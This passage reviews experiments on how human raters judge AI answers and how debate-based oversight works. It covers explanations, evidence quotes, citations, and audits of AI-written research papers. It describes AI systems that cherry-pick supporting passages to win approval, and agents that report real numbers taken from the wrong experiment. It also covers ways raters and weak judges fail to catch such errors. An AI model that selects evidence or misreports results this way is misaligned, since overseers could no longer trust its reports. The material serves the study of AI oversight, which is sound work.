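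The raters had no way of noticing this. Their average confidence in their own judgements was almost identical in the three groups, and they did not rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the paragraphs or the article. But the explanation group placed more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, rating it 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the article group and 4.3 in the paragraph group.

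The experiment put explanations at a greater disadvantage than its description suggests. The prompt told the explaining model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether the answer was right or wrong. Participants, however, had read that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, when in fact the same model had written the answers. Raters thus mistook a defense of the answer for an independent check, and an honest check would probably have misled them less. For some wrong answers, the model did not follow the prompt and explained why the answer was wrong, and the researchers left those explanations in. The setup is still realistic in one respect, because a chatbot explaining its own answer is usually defending a position it has already taken.

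Paragraphs also had a drawback, as raters who saw them rejected 16% of the correct answers, compared with 9% for readers of the full article. The problem seemed to be answers that summarised several parts of an article, such as the list of threats to an animal. On these, readers of the full article were significantly more accurate than the explanation group and somewhat more accurate than the paragraph group. On short answers, such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate. Irons and colleagues suggest that raters rejected answers that the paragraphs did not fully cover. Most technical claims are more like the summaries than the short answers.

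Another limit is that all of these raters judged only whether an answer matched an article, not whether the article was right. In the running example, a rater with the log of all 100 runs could confirm that the average gain was 2 points without learning whether the test measured anything useful.

### An experiment in which explanations did no visible harm

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found no such over-reliance on explanations. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, along with an AI's verdict on each claim and its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a control group read only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could click to open two short pieces of evidence.

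All but three participants opened some evidence, and 64% opened both pieces for every claim. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more often than the explanation (52%), the verdict (41%) or the certainty (31%).

| | Followed the AI when right | Followed the AI when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained | 76% | 39% |
| Uncertainty explained | 71% | 32% |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |

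The differences between the groups could be due to chance, and d′ is about 1.0 for each row. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes a later version of the study and reports a separate test of over-reliance, which also found no reliable difference.

This does not contradict the other experiments, because the control groups differed. The comparison group in the DeepMind study saw no verdict, whereas everyone in this experiment saw one, so any harm the verdict caused would be present in all three rows. This experiment measured what an explanation adds to a verdict and a certainty score when evidence is one click away. The CSIRO raters who read explanations had no access to the article, so they could not check the explanations against it.

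The question was different too, because participants chose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research" and did not have to say whether the claim was true. Someone with a vague doubt could ask for more research without penalty, and the researchers would count that as resisting bad advice. In the other two experiments, a doubtful rater normally had to commit to an answer. Participants here also declined to use about a quarter of the correct verdicts, which would be a serious loss if nobody was available to do the extra research.

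Warren and colleagues originally asked participants whether each claim was true or false. They changed the question after three trial sessions because participants were reading the evidence and paying little attention to the AI. Three sessions are limited evidence, but this behavior is encouraging because it is roughly what a developer would want from raters. The change also means that the final question directed more attention to the AI than a normal rating task would.

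Flaws in the explanations may also have been easier to spot. The explanations referred to particular passages in the evidence, and one participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading them. A fairly small open model wrote them, and Sun warns that stronger models may produce more persuasive ones. The experiment also can't rule out a moderate effect. With about 70 people per group and four wrong verdicts each, explanations of the verdict could have raised over-reliance by ten percentage points without the difference being distinguishable from chance.

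Explanations did reduce how much of the evidence people opened. In the control group, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given explanations. Participants followed the AI in 50% of decisions where they said they had used the evidence, and in 64% of the others. The data don't show whether reading the evidence made participants more critical or whether they turned to it when a verdict already looked doubtful.

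### Numbers as a false sign of credibility

Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources so that participants would not judge the evidence by its publisher, and told them to assume that all of it was reasonably reliable. Many still tried to judge its quality by its format and language, and most often by whether it contained statistics. One participant usually sided with the AI "if the evidence had actual numbers and data from respectable sources". Since nothing in the display identified a source as respectable, the researchers conclude that the numbers alone made the sources seem respectable.

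This comes from written comments, and the experiment did not vary whether the evidence contained numbers. The comments therefore show that some people use numbers in this way, but not how many do or how much this affects their decisions. They support the earlier suggestion that someone with no training may be impressed simply because a report contains a p-value.

Numbers in a language model's text are almost no indication that the text is accurate, because a model can invent a figure as easily as report one. The wrong answer about the threatened birds contained two precise percentages. The AI's report in the running example has six figures in two lines, and it would have just as many if no one had run the experiment.

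Numbers are also unusually easy to check against a source. A rater who knows nothing about birds can see that an article contains "from 53% to 22%" but not "35%". A number can therefore be useful evidence when shown beside a quote that contains it, but it is of very little use to the rater without the quote.

### AI summaries of the evidence

A summary falls between a quote and an explanation, since a model rewrites the source but gives no verdict. *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (Roitero, Wright and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries with full web pages. Two groups of 100 American workers rated 120 statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already graded on a six-level scale, from "Pants On Fire" to "True". Workers saw search results for each statement. Clicking a result opened either the full page or a bullet-point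 summary by Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

Both groups chose the same level as PolitiFact 31% of the time, compared with 17% for random choice, and their answers were off by about 1.3 levels on average. Workers with summaries completed about 15% more judgements in the same time.

This is weaker support for summaries than it seems. Accuracy was low in both groups, and no group worked without evidence, so the experiment cannot show whether the full pages helped. If they barely did, a summary could match them without helping much either. About 85% of workers also opened only one link per statement and never went past the first result, so for most workers the comparison was between one web page, chosen by the search engine's ranking, and a summary of that page.

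Workers with summaries agreed with one another more but were no more accurate, so they must have shared more of their mistakes. Reading the same short text would have that effect, because everyone would miss whatever the summary left out. Roitero and colleagues count the higher agreement as an advantage, but majority votes correct errors best when raters make different ones. The most common rating matched PolitiFact's for 42% of statements when workers read full pages and 38% when they read summaries. That difference could be due to chance, but it deserves a larger test before a developer replaces sources with summaries to save 15% of workers' time.

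### Who selects the evidence

Raters who see a quote draw their own conclusion, but a person or program has still chosen the quote. In these experiments the selection was more or less fair. The DeepMind system had learned from people who were trying to find the truth, and it searched for evidence on both sides. The CSIRO program selected quotes by matching words, so it could not choose them to support a particular conclusion.

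Neither method of selecting evidence was perfectly neutral. The DeepMind raters saw quotes from a run that had reached the AI's most common verdict, so when that verdict was wrong, they were reading the material that had led to it. Their accuracy did not suffer, which suggests that honestly chosen quotes can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. The CSIRO program included the AI's answer in its search query, so it favoured paragraphs that shared the answer's wording. When the answer was wrong, the search could return irrelevant paragraphs, but raters apparently took the lack of support as a reason to reject the answer.

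A system whose goal is approval of its claim, or whose training rewarded approval, could select passages very differently. Suppose each passage on a topic has a 70% chance of supporting a true claim and a 30% chance of supporting a false one, independently of the others. If a rater sees three randomly chosen passages and all support the claim, the likelihood ratio is (0.7 / 0.3)³, or 12.7. A rater who started at even odds should then be 93% sure that the claim is true.

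Suppose the AI reads ten passages and shows three supporting ones whenever it can find them. It will find three for nearly every true claim, but also for 62% of false ones, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.6 and the rater should be only 62% sure that the claim is true. If it reads twenty passages, it will find three for 96% of false claims, and the quotes then provide almost no evidence that the claim is true.

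| How the three supporting quotes were chosen | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 12.7 | 93% |
| Best three of 10 passages | 1.6 | 62% |
| Best three of 20 passages | 1.04 | 51% |

The rater sees the same display in all three cases, with three genuine quotes from real sources. Checking that the quotes are word for word does not reveal the problem, which is what the AI left out. The AI can also quote selectively from its own data. In the running example, a useless method would still have improved the score in about 50 of the 100 runs, so the system could easily quote three successes from the log.

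Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive. Their participants seemed fairly alert to cherry-picking, but each had only two short documents to read, and longer or more technical ones would make omissions harder to notice. None of these experiments gave raters quotes deliberately chosen to mislead them. The closest is the CSIRO explanation group, where the researchers told a model to justify every answer. Raters accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, though they read the model's prose, not one-sided quotes.

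A developer can reduce the danger by not letting the system that made the claim choose the passages. A fixed search program could choose them instead, or a separate system could look for the strongest evidence against the claim and show it beside the evidence in favour. Showing how many passages the system read, and how many of them disagreed, would let a rater tell the rows of the table apart, provided that ordinary software did the counting. Any of these methods still needs a negative control on known false claims. Using another AI model for that check is also risky. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) treats selective but true evidence as a separate category, and reports that AI judges under-use such verdicts even when their instructions allow them.

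## Citations and source labels: experiments and audits of real AI output

In most of the previous section's experiments, raters could read the evidence on or near the rating page. Commercial AI systems usually attach a link instead, so raters have to find the evidence themselves. From the link alone, a rater might conclude that the source exists, is reputable, or supports the claim. Opening the link confirms that the source exists, and the publisher's name gives some idea of its reputation, but the rater has to read the relevant passage to tell whether it supports the claim. The two citations in the running example could lead to real papers in good journals that tested a different method.

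### Citations and trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, assigned 4,927 American adults to different versions of nine answers on topics such as gun control and vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. One group saw the answers without references and another saw them with clickable links. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, completeness and three similar qualities, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

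Links raised trust by 0.09 points, a very small effect. Replacing one of an answer's links with a broken or irrelevant one did not significantly change trust. Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid, but they tested this more narrowly, by changing only one link per answer.

Google's system had gotten two of the nine answers wrong. It had recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for adults aged 19 to 26, although the article it cited gave a much wider age range. It had also suggested that governments fight inflation with higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and had cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding links significantly raised trust in the inflation answer, even though readers could have spotted the error from the cited article's title. Links did not significantly raise trust in the vaccine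 answer.

The experiment measured trust and willingness to share, not whether participants could tell good answers from bad ones. The researchers counted clicks anywhere on the page, including on the rating questions, and didn't record how many links participants opened. They found about one extra click for every three answers with links.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, which were either "valid" or "random". The valid citations were the top Google results for the text of the answer, and nobody had checked whether they supported it. The random ones came from other participants' questions. Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. Here too, the researchers measured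 only trust.

They also report that random citations earned 0.27 points less trust than valid ones, but most of that gap was probably a chance difference between the two groups of people. The citations appeared as bare numerals such as "[1]", and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over the numeral, which they did for 9.8% of the cited answers. For those answers alone to produce the gap, their ratings would have had to fall by nearly 3 points on average. Answers whose random citations people checked averaged 7.55, only about half a point below cited answers in general. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent observations, which makes all of its results, including the main effect of citations, look more certain than they are.

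### When sources improve accuracy

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy. Its 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. The AI's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so the experiment shows the effect of good sources.

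The last two columns treat each row as one rater who accepts or rejects the AI's answers.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong | Average | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

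Links helped participants whether the AI was right or wrong, so they improved discrimination. Explanations mostly made participants more likely to accept the AI's answers. Even with links, participants did little better than chance. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Without links, the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones, which is why d′ is negative in the first two rows. Raters can face the same problem with technical claims when the truth is counterintuitive.

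Participants opened at least one link in 26% of the cases that included links, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. More careful people may open more links, which could explain some of this difference. People who had opened a relevant page still accepted the AI's wrong answer 63% of the time. A link leads to a whole page, where the reader has to find the right sentence and recognise that it contradicts the AI.

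When the AI was wrong, links also raised participants' confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, although most of those answers were incorrect. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had no sources. Rejecting answers for this reason works only if it is harder for an AI system to attach links to false claims than to true ones.

Raters can sometimes find an error without leaving the page. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. Participants were right 30% of the time when a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself, and 17% of the time when it was consistent. Even when the explanation contradicted itself, they still accepted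 the wrong answer about 70% of the time.

### How often people open sources

Outside experiments, people rarely open the sources of an AI answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to those pages. They were also less likely to click on an ordinary search result when there was an AI Overview (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one). The data can't establish that AI Overviews caused this difference, because searches that produce them may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

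Unlike people searching the web, raters are responsible for checking answers, but asking them to judge accuracy may not be enough to make them check the sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI systems. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references but clicked on only about 12% of them. Their satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5.

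Hedges can prompt people to check sources more often. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot study with only six people. Participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. After opening a source, they accepted 58% of the answers with a relevant citation and 16% of those with an irrelevant one. However, half of the answers were correct in both cases, so an irrelevant citation did not make an answer more likely to be wrong.

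| Setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google searches (Chapekis and colleagues) | Clicking on a cited source | 1% of visits |
| Rating trust in a chatbot (Ding and colleagues) | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers |
| Students judging ChatGPT's accuracy (Ouyang and Narechania) | Clicking on a reference | 12% |
| Online quiz (Kim and colleagues) | Opening at least one of three links | 26% of answers |
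| Quiz in a laboratory, without and with a hedge (Sohn and colleagues) | Opening the source | 30% and 70% of answers |
| Thinking aloud during a study session (Kim and colleagues) | Clicking on sources | 64% |

The highest click rates come from small studies in which participants probably felt watched, so a developer who measures clicking in such a setting should expect paid raters working alone to click less. Convenience may also matter. Nearly everyone in the experiment by Warren's team opened some of the evidence when it was short and one click away.

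Experts often skip the check too. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations in research papers, 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. A "peer-reviewed" label is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked a paper's citations.

Some AI reports contain far more citations than a rater would have time to open. Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), writes reports of 1,500 to 4,000 words. A typical report has about 75 in-text citations, according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026). Participants in the online quiz spent about a minute longer on a question when they opened a source. At that rate, opening a source for all 75 citations would add over an hour. Nearly all of Asta's citations linked to a publication, but a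 working link does not show that the publication supports the sentence that cites it.

### What audits of citations find

In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited commercial search engines that write answers with citations. They found that the citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, according to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026). Those systems are long out of date. Sohn and colleagues cite a later estimate that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations fail to support the answer. The two figures do not show how much AI systems have improved, because the first counts sentences and the second counts citations.

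A reference can come from a reputable source without supporting the claim it is cited for. Ouyang and Narechania collected 1,517 references from nine AI systems in July 2025 and scored them from 1 to 4 on several criteria, including authority (the source's expertise), relevance and accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen3 came second on authority (3.22) but last on relevance (2.03) and accuracy (2.27). Mistral's model came last on authority (2.36) but second on relevance (3.48). A rater who relied on the publisher's name would have ranked Qwen3 above Mistral's model, even though Qwen3's references were less relevant and less accurate.

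The scoring method may have caused some of this contrast. References that did not exist or would not open automatically received the lowest score for relevance and accuracy, but the researchers judged their authority from whatever details were available. An invented article in a famous journal could therefore score well on authority. Raters face the same problem, since a model can generate a famous journal's name as easily as an obscure one. One researcher did most of the scoring. Relevance also meant only that a source was on the right topic, which is a lower standard than supporting a particular sentence.

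None of the experiments on citations described here varied the source's reputation, so they cannot show whether a label such as "peer-reviewed" or "preprint" would make raters more accurate. An AI system that cites leading journals for everything it writes would make the "peer-reviewed" label useless, even if papers in those journals are more reliable than most. For claims about AI itself, "preprint" may also do little to help raters tell good work from bad, because researchers in the field routinely post both as preprints first.

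### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

When an AI system reports its own research, the source of a number is usually a results file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined papers that nine AI agents had written about their own experiments. The papers came from the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, in which an AI judge had passed only 21 of 135 submissions for research integrity. The researchers looked for the origin of individual numbers to find out whether the agents had invented the results in the other 114.

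Human annotators labelled 211 numerical results from 17 of the submissions and found that the agents' files supported 158 of them. Of the other 53, six had no source in the files and 47 were real values that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another reported the baseline's score as the new method's. A third reported a "multiplier" of 1.57 that was actually the number of seconds a step had taken.

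A rater could easily miss this kind of error even with the files open. If the 2-point gain in the running example belonged to another method, a rater who searched the log would still find the number. A program that checked only whether each number appeared somewhere in an agent's files accepted at least 87% of the unsupported numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that uses ordinary software and no language model. It first finds every entry in the results files that matches the reported number after rounding. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label the entry:

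score = words in common / √(distinct words in either × words around the number)

Finally, the checker repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered values, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 in place of 0.4583. It certifies the number only if its score is high enough and none of the altered values scores as high. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched an entry named "half_chain_entropy_bits", and the checker certified it. In another, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify the result.

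Annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications (92%), but the checker certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the others had support too. In the final test sample, adjusted to represent all results in the papers, about 69 in 100 results were traceable to the right source. The checker would certify about 23 of these and only one of the other 31. A rater who accepted everything would judge 69 of the 100 correctly, while one who accepted only certified results would judge about 53 correctly. A certificate is strong evidence that a number has support (its likelihood ratio is around 9), but a missing certificate is only weak evidence that the number lacks support. A rating page should mark uncertified numbers as "not confirmed" rather than "unsupported".

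The researchers also gave the evidence to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 95% of the supported numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. Among numbers not used in tuning, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were supported. A developer could automatically certify the numbers that both accept and have people check the rest.

Numbers in papers by some AI systems deserve more trust than those in papers by others. On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in papers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and between 8% and 17% for seven of the other eight agents. One of the seven was Claude Opus 5.5, which the AI judge had rated highly for integrity. The judge looked at only a few headline numbers per paper, and the researchers suggest that Opus may have reported those correctly and the rest less carefully, though they have not confirmed this.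 A certificate shows only that a number came from the right experiment, not that the experiment was sound.

### Summaries that claim more than the source

An AI's sentence can claim more than its source does, even when the citation is real, reputable and on topic. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. The models often left out details that limited the conclusions. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people.

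The 4.85 figure is an odds ratio, so it does not mean that the models overgeneralised 4.85 times as often. For example, if 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives about 1.21, which is a rate of 55%, less than three times as high. That is still a large difference, and the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones. The newest, such as ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so the size of the problem may have changed.

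Overgeneralisation is hard for raters to detect because every visible part of the citation can be correct. Suppose a paper reports a gain of 2 points for small models on one test, and an AI system cites it for the claim that "the method improves performance". A rater who opens the paper will find both the method and the improvement. To see the problem, the rater has to notice that the AI left out "for small models on one test" and realise that the method might not work elsewhere. A program that looks for matching words or numbers would also miss the omission. Showing the source's own statement of its limits beside the AI's sentence would make the omission easier to see, though a non-expert might still not know that it matters.

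### Links compared with passages checked by software

How much citations help a rater depends on how often they fail to support the claim and how often the rater finds out. Suppose that 60 of 100 claims are true, and that citations support 90% of the true claims and either 30% or 70% of the false ones. A source can support a false claim because the source is wrong or because the AI searched until it found something favourable. Suppose also that raters accept every claim whose source they don't open. When they do open a source, they always judge correctly whether it supports the claim, and they accept the claim only if it does. The opening rates of 1%, 26% and 64% come from the studies above, and the other figures are invented.

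| How raters learn whether the source supports the claim | Accuracy if sources support 30% of false claims | Accuracy if sources support 70% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| They open 1% of sources | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| They open 26% | 65.7% | 61.6% |
| They open 64% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| They open all of them | 82.0% | 66.0% |
| Software labels every citation and is wrong one time in ten | 75.6% | 62.8% |

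In the first column, raters would have to open 71% of the sources to do as well as they would with the imperfect software label, a larger share than raters opened in any of the larger studies. In the second column, they would have to open 47%, but the sources reveal so little about false claims that neither method helps much. The comparison overstates the benefit of links, because many people who opened a relevant source in the online quiz still accepted the wrong answer. It also assumes that unopened links do no harm, but adding links could lower accuracy if they make raters more willing to accept false claims they would otherwise have rejected.

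Raters need a label they can use. Li and Aral tested a similar label by highlighting sentences in green if Google had found similar content elsewhere and in orange if it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered trust in the answers by 0.16 points on average, and orange alone lowered it more than both colours together. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so the results do not show whether they doubted the right sentences. Showing the passage that the software had checked, marked as supporting the sentence, contradicting it or inconclusive, would be more informative. Raters could then catch some of the software's mistakes without searching a whole page.

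For a long report, a rater can also check a random sample of citations. If a quarter of the 75 citations in a report fail to support their sentences, opening five at random will reveal at least one failure about 78% of the time. If only four of the 75 fail, the chance drops to about 25%. The rater, or preferably a program, has to choose the five at random, because an AI system's citations may be most reliable for the headline claims that people are most likely to check.

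## Oversight experiments: opposing arguments and models trained for approval

A program can check whether a source supports a sentence, but it will not find the contrary evidence that an AI system left out. An opponent might find it, having a reason to look. In a debate, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks one. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge hears only one adviser, arguing for one answer. The experimenters assign that answer, which is wrong half of the time.

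Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Debate is meant to reduce the danger that a model trained on human ratings may learn to defend whatever raters will accept. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes consultancy as a worst case of this kind of training.

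### What an opponent adds

Suppose, as before, that a passage has a 70% chance of supporting a true claim and a 30% chance of supporting a false one. An AI system reads ten passages and shows three favourable ones if it can find them. If the claim is equally likely to be true or false, a rater who accepts it whenever three passages appear will be right 69% of the time.

Suppose an opponent also reads the same ten passages and shows three unfavourable ones if it can. In 62% of cases, whether the claim is true or false, the rater sees three passages on each side and has to guess. In the other cases, one side has fewer than three, and the rater can nearly always tell which answer is right. Overall accuracy is again 69%.

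The opponent protects the rater from false certainty. Someone who mistook three one-sided quotes for a random sample would be 93% sure of the claim, whereas three quotes on each side correctly suggest even odds. But a second set of quotes doesn't make the rater more accurate. A count of all ten passages would raise accuracy to 90%. A reply might also help, for instance by adding the sentence that follows a misleading quote. Jain and colleagues showed their raters a pair of opposing outputs without replies, and it didn't help.

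### Debates with verified quotations

Debate first helped judges in experiments on reading comprehension. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team, to act as both advisers and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, which the advisers could read and the judge could not. An adviser could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the website highlighted the quotes so that the judge knew they were genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 played the advisers, judges did equally well in both formats.

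AI advisers did better in a later experiment that used similar stories. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Software checked every quote against the story and marked it as verified or unverified.

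Without those marks, a judge would have two conflicting accounts of a story they couldn't see and no way to detect an invented quote. An adviser can still mislead by quoting selectively, but an opponent can respond by quoting more of the text. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the judges' errors in consultancy to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence. In debate, 46% of errors arose because the honest adviser missed an important argument or quote, which a more skilled adviser might have found.

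Khan and colleagues also made their advisers more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. With AI judges, this raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. Consultants had the same quotation tool as debaters, so verified quotes alone did not stop persuasive advisers from misleading judges.

These judges lacked only access to the story, and could easily follow passages quoted from it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage weakens when judges can read the passage themselves, which suggests that some of that advantage comes from debaters supplying evidence. Raters with no training in a field may also need the evidence explained.

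### The October 2026 experiment with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on technical subjects without a hidden text. They analysed the judgements of 507 online participants whose first language was English. There were ten questions on each of ten scientific and technological subjects, such as nuclear fusion and exascale computing, and each question offered one true and one false statement. On supersonic aircraft, for example, participants decided whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only supported exploratory research into them.

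Participants chose a statement and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. They chose again after reading a three-round debate in which a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended each statement in at most 100 words per turn. In the consultancy condition, they exchanged messages with a single adviser over three rounds. They saw the advisers' text but had no source to check it against, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up.

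A third group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject, which tested whether what they had learned carried over.

| Condition | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 | 57 → 73 |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 | 53 → 57 |

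The p-values include a correction for multiple tests. The test in the last row compares final accuracy with guessing, because participants answered different questions before and after.

Consultancy changed more minds than debate did. Of the 80 people who talked to a consultant, 34 switched answers, 16 to the right one and 18 to the wrong one. That split is roughly what would happen if people tended to believe the consultant, who was wrong half the time. After debates, 19 people switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one.

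The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% still overstates the effect of debate. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even random switching would have raised its score a little. With only 92 people, the true rate after the debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%, a range that includes guessing. But if the 23 people who changed their answers had switched at random, about 14 would have moved to the right answer and nine to the wrong one. In fact 19 moved to the right answer and four to the wrong one, which points to a real effect. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, about 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. That improvement is real but modest, and far smaller than what judges achieved with verified quotes, though the tasks and judges differed too much to attribute the whole gap to the quotes.

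Carro and colleagues say that the benefit transfers to related questions, based largely on the two debate groups in the table ending with nearly the same accuracy. This evidence is weak because the 58.4% accuracy was not significantly better than guessing, and the true difference between the groups could have been anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

Raters' confidence rose most after consultancy, even though their accuracy did not rise, so a developer who chose a display by asking raters how sure they felt would have picked one that did not help. Among people who had read a debate, however, more confident judgements were more often correct. In a pooled sample, 61% of all judgements were correct, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy by only one more percentage point and left 28% of the judgements.

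Combining raters' answers also helped. Carro and colleagues sorted participants into groups of three afterwards and used each group's majority answer. The groups' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussing a debate in a chat room did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

The false side may have been unusually easy to refute. The researchers required each adviser to stay consistent with a broad position on the subject, so one had to argue as though reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed, while its opponent cited Concorde. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 experiment on the more familiar subjects of COVID-19 and climate change, also found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. It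 reports 70.1% accuracy for the human judges.

### AI systems as judges

AI models that judged the same debates had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068), and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The first two had much less room to improve than people did because they already knew most of the answers, and even Claude Sonnet 4's reduced score was well above the human one. In other tests, the researchers instructed models to hold a false belief, and most models rarely gave it up. The researchers acknowledge that this may partly measure how well a model follows instructions. The title's claim that weaker AI models "do not" correct themselves is therefore too broad.

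Elasky and colleagues give a more useful account of when opposition helps an AI judge. A strong model proposes an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic chooses whether to agree or disagree. The judge, a weaker model, can see the whole problem. Compared with consultancy, the critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five model pairings tested and made no measurable difference in the other two. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected changed little.

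In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. Neither was true in the failed pairings. The successful judges did their own checking in at least 78% of the correct verdicts reviewed. One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, did so in 67–82% of such verdicts without a critic but only 16–31% with one. It summarised the objection instead of testing it, much as some human raters looked up less when shown an AI explanation. Because there were only five pairings and the two conditions always occurred together, the experiment cannot show which matters more.

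Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. A developer might therefore show human raters one independent objection instead of a long debate. The objection would need to name something a non-expert can check, such as an input on which a program fails. This experiment did not test whether human raters would check it.

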